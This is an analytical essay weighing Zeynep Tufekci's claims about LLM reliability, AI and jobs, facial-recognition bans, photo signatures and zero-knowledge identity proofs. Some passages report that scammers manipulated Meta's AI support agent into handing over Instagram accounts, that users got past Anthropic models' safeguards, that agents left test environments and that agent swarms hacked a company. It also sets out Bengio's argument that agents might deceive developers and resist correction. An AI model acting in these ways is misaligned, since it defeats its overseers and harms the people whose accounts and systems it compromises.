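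Tufekci generally avoids predictions, but "never" is a bold one, and the evidence on whether LLMs can check themselves is mixed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models often made their reasoning worse when they reviewed it without outside help. Since then, companies have trained models by rewarding correct answers, which encourages them to go back over doubtful steps. The column mentions only training on human approval and written instructions to the model. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. They would have been very unlikely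 to manage that if they couldn't tell a sound step from a merely plausible one.

Even if she is right about LLMs on their own, her forecast about jobs doesn't follow, because companies rarely use them that way. She concedes this near the end. The industry is building rule-based software around LLMs to contain them and check their results, and such tools "could, in theory, make most human jobs work more like coding". If they do, her exception for coding would cover most jobs.

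Her examples are also weaker than they look. She cites an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly promised a refund and a McDonald's drive-through bot that added hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to an order. But the Air Canada customer used the chatbot in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and McDonald's began its trial with IBM in 2021, so probably neither system was an LLM of the kind she describes. Her newest case is more relevant. Scammers got Meta's AI support agent to hand over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House. Human help-desk staff fall for such tricks too, but rarely on that scale.

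The column also conflicts with her main thesis. If an employer will screen applicants with a cheap tool that is often wrong, it might use one to answer its customers as well. Saying that AI can't replace people because it lacks human intelligence also relies on the benchmark she tells everyone else to drop. The two positions are consistent only if it matters who is harmed by the mistakes. Rejected applicants suffer from bad screening, whereas Air Canada had to compensate its customer. Tufekci doesn't make this distinction, but it would give her a better argument than the one about plausibility. It would also predict that AI takes over first where the people harmed by its errors can't complain.

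Her speakers' agency is less sure than she is that human skills are safe. Leigh Bureau's *Zeynep Tufekci* advertises a talk for educators based on the premise that generative AI may soon outperform people at skills that used to be in demand. The column is a better guide to her own view.

### How the column stands in late 2026

AI proofs of famous conjectures fit her exemption well. A model can write its proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so nobody needs to trust the model to judge whether the proof is correct.

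The Remote Labor Index is harder for her to explain. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and people judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. No program can check an animation in that way. *Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) gives 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. The model still fails on most projects, and a job involves more than a series of well-described projects. But "no upgrades" was a claim about the trend, and the score rose sixteenfold in about a year.

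Medical diagnosis is another field without an automatic check at the bedside. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. As Microsoft first described it in 2025, the system had a language model play a panel of doctors, one of whom challenged the leading diagnosis. The checking therefore came largely from further use of an LLM, which she says cannot do it. The cases were simulated, without real patients who may be frightened and leave out symptoms, and the results don't address her example of surgery. They do suggest that she draws the line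 in the wrong place. Hospitals eventually learn what was wrong with many patients, so a company can train and test a model on old cases even if nothing can check its answer to a new one.

The evaluator METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports a figure of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Most of these tasks are in software and have checkable answers, so this progress fits her exemption. METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which she would not expect.

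Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan partly support her in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. That is a sounder reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment than any in her column, because it still holds if the models keep improving, as all three expect.

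Employment figures are mixed too. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in relative terms in the jobs most exposed to AI, by 16 per cent in their later estimate. Those jobs include software development, as she would predict, but also customer service, which she had called safe. Still, a fall among beginners is far from mass unemployment. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, replies in Fortune that entry-level work grew where AI assists people.

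### The case for catastrophic risk

Bengio presented the opposing view of AI's dangers at the same NeurIPS conference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, sets it out most fully. Companies are building agents that plan and act for themselves, and the paper argues that training them to imitate people and earn rewards can give them goals nobody chose. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough agent might deceive its developers and resist correction, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Bengio would rather build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own.

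Bengio's argument doesn't assume that AI is a human on a chip, so Tufekci's point that LLMs are a different kind of thing doesn't refute it. He also shares some of her premises. She writes in the column that "we can't fully control generative models", that they are black boxes, and that users reportedly got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models soon after their release. She concludes that such systems are too unreliable to replace workers, while Bengio concludes that they are too unreliable to be given power.

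She could reply that a plausibility engine would fail at any long scheme. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. But that calculation assumes the agent never notices and repairs an error, which it can do in the domains she describes as verifiable. These include breaking into a computer, where an attempt either works or fails, and much of the programming needed to build better AI. AI companies have already disclosed cases in which agents left their test environments. Her objection is stronger against schemes that depend on persuading people or outmanoeuvring governments, where an agent gets no quick and reliable signal that it has made a mistake.

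## What she wants governments and engineers to do

Tufekci thinks that AI models will spread whatever anyone does but that the law can forbid particular uses of them, and she bases her advice to governments on this distinction. She wants engineers to develop ways to show that a picture or a person is genuine without putting everyone under surveillance.

### Banning a use

Tufekci told Bremmer in 2023 that she feared anyone would soon be able to point a camera at a stranger and get a name, which would end anonymity in public. She said the technology was inevitable because the science is old and only the data had been missing, so governments can't guard it as they guard enriched uranium. But they can still say "You cannot put facial recognition software on phones" and forbid databases of faces, as they forbid heavy metals in food and paint, according to the GZERO Media transcript.

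Taken literally, her ban would cover a phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face. She presumably meant software that compares one face with millions, and a law would have to make that distinction.

The food comparison also has limits. American regulators don't ban heavy metals in food outright, because crops take them up from the soil. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration set a guideline of 10 parts per billion of lead for most baby food. The comparison works better for companies that sell face searches than for people who download a model, because an inspector can test a jar and trace it to a factory but has no such test for software that someone runs at home.

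When Bremmer asked Tufekci which regulation was on the right track, she wouldn't pick one. She was hopeful because so many governments were trying, and she wanted them to work as companies do, by putting out a rule, seeing how it works and revising it. She also wanted them to start early. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had told her the week before that it is hard to "retrofit guardrails", because companies create "facts on the ground" and governments become reluctant to touch a profitable business. The history of lead paint supports Ardern's point, since France restricted it in 1909 but the United States didn't ban it from homes until 1978. Most governments have not started early with AI. Almost three years after the interview, *Holding up more voices in this big week* (Palfrey, 2026) still described a field with "very few meaningful limits from governments of any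 kind".

In Vermont in early 2024, she told Brown that she doesn't leave the matter to users' good intentions because each technology makes some outcomes more likely than others. She therefore disagrees with people who call AI "just a tool". She again used the example of nuclear weapons, saying that a world that has them can last only if something strongly discourages their use, and that having a nuclear war every other year "is not a viable path". She said society should choose among possible paths on the basis of "democratic legitimacy and the public interest", and complained that a few unaccountable people had made those choices for social media.

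### How limits on facial recognition have fared

Several governments have tried something like the bans she proposed. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or security cameras. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies that record the geometry of their faces without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, and in 2021 it shut down its facial recognition system and deleted more than a billion face templates.

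Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photos from the web, has been harder to stop. It agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private American companies, but it still sells searches to police. French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators have fined it about €90 million in total, but it has no office in the EU and has largely ignored the fines.

Of the measures she wants, limits on government have been the least successful. San Francisco barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that police there and in Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that American immigration agents were identifying people by pointing a phone at them, a use she had wanted to ban. Private individuals can do it too. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's camera glasses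 to a public face-search site and got strangers' names on the spot.

Bans have worked best against large companies with money to lose. This is a problem for Tufekci because she is at least as worried about governments, and a government that wants to use a technology would have to ban itself from using it.

### Did she turn against regulation in 2025?

The Tech's report on her February 2025 MIT lecture seems to show a change of mind. In the reporter's paraphrase, she called attempts to regulate, restrict or control generative AI "the wrong approach" and said regulation was unlikely to work in the long run. He quotes only one sentence of hers on the subject, about the naivety of expecting AI to be "your tool and your tool alone". The reasons he gives are that America couldn't keep the secret of nuclear weapons and that an LLM is much easier to copy than a bomb. Those reasons count against trying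 to lock models away but have no bearing on whether a city can ban face searches.

Her New York Times column of the same month, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* (2025), supports the narrower reading. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model about as good as America's best, apparently at a fraction of the cost and despite American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Tufekci concluded that containment had always been "futile". The central idea behind AI dates from the 1940s, and the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, can sometimes fit on a USB stick. She wanted the government to strengthen computer networks against attack "instead of just regulating exports", and to look at how companies and governments could use existing AI to erode people's rights. She had told Bremmer much the same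 in 2023.

Her view of one policy did change. In 2023 she included President Biden's executive order on AI among efforts that had "pluses". In the column she presents it as part of the failed approach, describing it only as a set of "safety and security mandates". But the order also addressed two of her main causes: it directed agencies to guard against discrimination when AI helps decide who gets benefits or jobs, and it called for ways to authenticate digital content. President Trump had revoked the order two weeks before her column appeared.

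Her nuclear comparison also shifted. In the lecture, according to The Tech, she said that nuclear weapons spread despite American secrecy. In the column, she wrote that nuclear controls "had a clear effect". Both are true. The knowledge leaked, but only nine countries have the bomb, largely because enriched uranium is hard to make.

AI also depends on advanced chips, which are hard to make. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, never money. Export limits didn't stop DeepSeek, but they may have slowed it, and the column barely considers whether a delay is worthwhile. Chips also matter after a model leaks. One person can run a small model on a laptop, but serving a billion people takes enormous data centres, and Tufekci herself says AI changes society through its use at scale.

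Days before Tufekci's column, Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of America's communications regulator, warned that some people would use DeepSeek to argue for dropping oversight of American technology companies. Someone could quote the first half of her column to support that argument, but she ends it by saying that the interests of a few large companies "aren't good proxies" for the public's.

### Guardrails, pollution and the London panel

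By 2026 Tufekci was asking for regulation. At Elon University in March, she said that societies had "regulated, assimilated, grappled with" hard technologies before, according to the university, and that "We have to create the right incentives", according to Elon News Network. In London in June, according to the Fulbright Commission, she urged governments to make guardrails mandatory and said that regulating technology has support from both American parties. She compared the harm to letting companies pollute "without requiring them to clean up", and called on people and organisations to resist having AI forced into every digital platform.

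Tufekci faulted the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, for turning a public problem into a matter of individual consent. The criticism follows from her comparison with pollution, since nobody asks each resident to consent to a factory's smoke. In her hiring example, an applicant who agreed to share holiday photos had no idea that software might infer depression from them. But the GDPR does more than ask for consent. It also limits decisions made entirely by machine, and regulators used it to fine Clearview.

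She also wanted lawyers' licensing rules loosened. According to the Fulbright Commission, she thought that AI could make wills, estate planning and insurance work cheaper if a professional checked the results, but that lawyers' licensing monopolies were an obstacle.

Elena Simperl, co-director of the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Michelle Donelan joined her for a discussion afterwards. King's College London says the three talked about "what good regulation might look like", but neither host attributes a position to Simperl or Donelan in its summary. Donelan's record in office suggests where she might differ from Tufekci. To encourage innovation, her department's 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law.

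### How a camera can sign a photo

At NeurIPS, Yin recorded her as asking for technological solutions, "not nostalgia or prohibition". Her August 2025 column, in The San Juan Daily Star's reprint, lists several candidates without explaining them. The most developed is the *digital signature*, which can show where a photo came from:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, in a sealed part of the camera's chip. It also publishes or vouches for a matching public key.
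2. When someone takes a photo, the camera computes a *hash* of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. The camera combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, and attaches it to the photo.
4. A viewer's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly forge one that does.

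A valid signature proves that a device with that key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the event happened, because a camera will also sign a photo of a staged scene or of a screen. In September 2025 a photographer used a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III to make it sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificates. A missing signature doesn't prove that a photo is fake, since most genuine photos have none.

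Tufekci told the Elon students that the necessary technologies were "just barely developed", which is too pessimistic about signatures. Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that support a common standard, C2PA, and Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photo, using a new key each time so that nobody can link two photos to the same owner. The New York legislator Alex Bores has called deepfakes a "solvable problem" (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’*).

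The bigger obstacle is that the signature often doesn't reach the viewer. Poynter, a journalism institute, complains that platforms often strip out the data people need to judge an image. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. In Transformer's *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*, the head of the human rights group WITNESS warned that realistic fakes were spreading before companies had fully committed to safeguards. A California law passed in 2025 will require large platforms to keep and display such data from January 2027.

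Her own example suggests that rules like this matter. She told NeurIPS that *public-key cryptography*, the mathematics behind these signatures, first let strangers communicate securely. Websites began using it in the 1990s, but most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. Encryption became normal only after a non-profit gave away the necessary certificates and browsers started warning people about sites without them.

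### How an account could prove that it belongs to a person

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a website wants one real person behind each account. A passport office checks a woman's documents and signs a credential tied to a secret number on her phone. The phone proves to the website that it holds a credential from that office, without showing which one. It also computes a tag from the secret number and the website's name. The tag is the same each time, so she can't open a second account there. Her tag is different on every other site, so the sites can't use their tags to track her.

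The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a simple way to prove that you know a secret without revealing it. The woman has a secret number *x* and has published *y* = *g*^*x*, where *g* is a number everyone knows. The arithmetic wraps around at a huge prime number, like hours on a clock, which makes it infeasible to work out *x* from *y*.

1. She picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*^*r*.
2. The website sends back a random number *c*.
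3. She replies with *s* = *r* + *cx*.
4. The website checks that *g*^*s* = *t* × *y*^*c*.

The check works because *g*^(*r* + *cx*) equals *g*^*r* × (*g*^*x*)^*c*. An impostor could pass only by guessing *c* in advance. The website learns nothing about *x*, because it could have written a convincing record of the exchange by itself, by choosing *s* and *c* first and then calculating a *t* that fits. Credential systems use the same principle to prove a more complicated statement.

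None of this shows that the woman herself is using the account. She could sell her credential or let an AI agent post for her. Narula (2025), who works on such technologies, similarly points out that encryption doesn't protect a message if the recipient shares a screenshot. She concludes that privacy technology isn't an answer by itself and probably needs "thoughtful policy". The passport office also has to be honest, since it could invent people or refuse to recognise real ones.

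Some of these systems are already in use. Google added zero-knowledge proofs to its digital wallet in 2025 so that people could prove their age without giving a name or birthday, and EU countries must offer their citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to establish that each is a unique human, then uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who they are. It had enrolled about 17 million people by late 2025.

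In London, Tufekci warned particularly about iris scans because they could leave a few technology companies holding billions of people's biometric records. World says it deletes the iris images and splits the remaining data among several organisations, but people still have to trust the scanner. In 2025, a Kenyan court ordered the project to delete data it had collected in Kenya. Zero-knowledge proofs protect people from the website that checks the proofs, but not from whoever enrols those people.

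### The case for limiting development

People who fear a catastrophe want governments to act before anyone can use a dangerous model. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) that the United States, China and other countries should jointly stop superintelligence. Tufekci's argument that models are easy to copy applies to existing models, so it doesn't rebut his proposal to prevent companies from training new ones. Training takes huge numbers of chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and she concedes in the DeepSeek column that developing a model like ChatGPT is "a very costly process". She could reply that the cost keeps falling, as DeepSeek showed, so a limit on training would have to tighten every year.

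In September 2026 some of the companies moved towards limits too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Hendrix (2026, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*) describes as a response to a crisis over AI safety. Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Tufekci suspects such warnings serve the companies that make them, and Barrett (2026, *Making Sense of AI Dread?*) calls them misdirection.

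Yet Barrett also mentions that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. In the DeepSeek column, Tufekci had dismissed as fantasy the worry that a "future rogue A.I." would attack people. Her advice to strengthen networks was still good. But a ban on uses is aimed at people who decide to use AI for something forbidden. Hacking was already illegal, and the ban did not stop agents that had no instructions to hack anyone.

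*Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) quotes one of the scientists known as the godfathers of AI, who wants AI treated like medicine or aviation. A company has to show that a drug or an airliner is safe before selling it, whereas regulators mostly check food once it is on sale. Tufekci's pollution principle could make an AI company pay for the damage its agents do, which would give it a reason to be careful. But the company would pay only afterwards, and some damage would be too great for any company to pay for.
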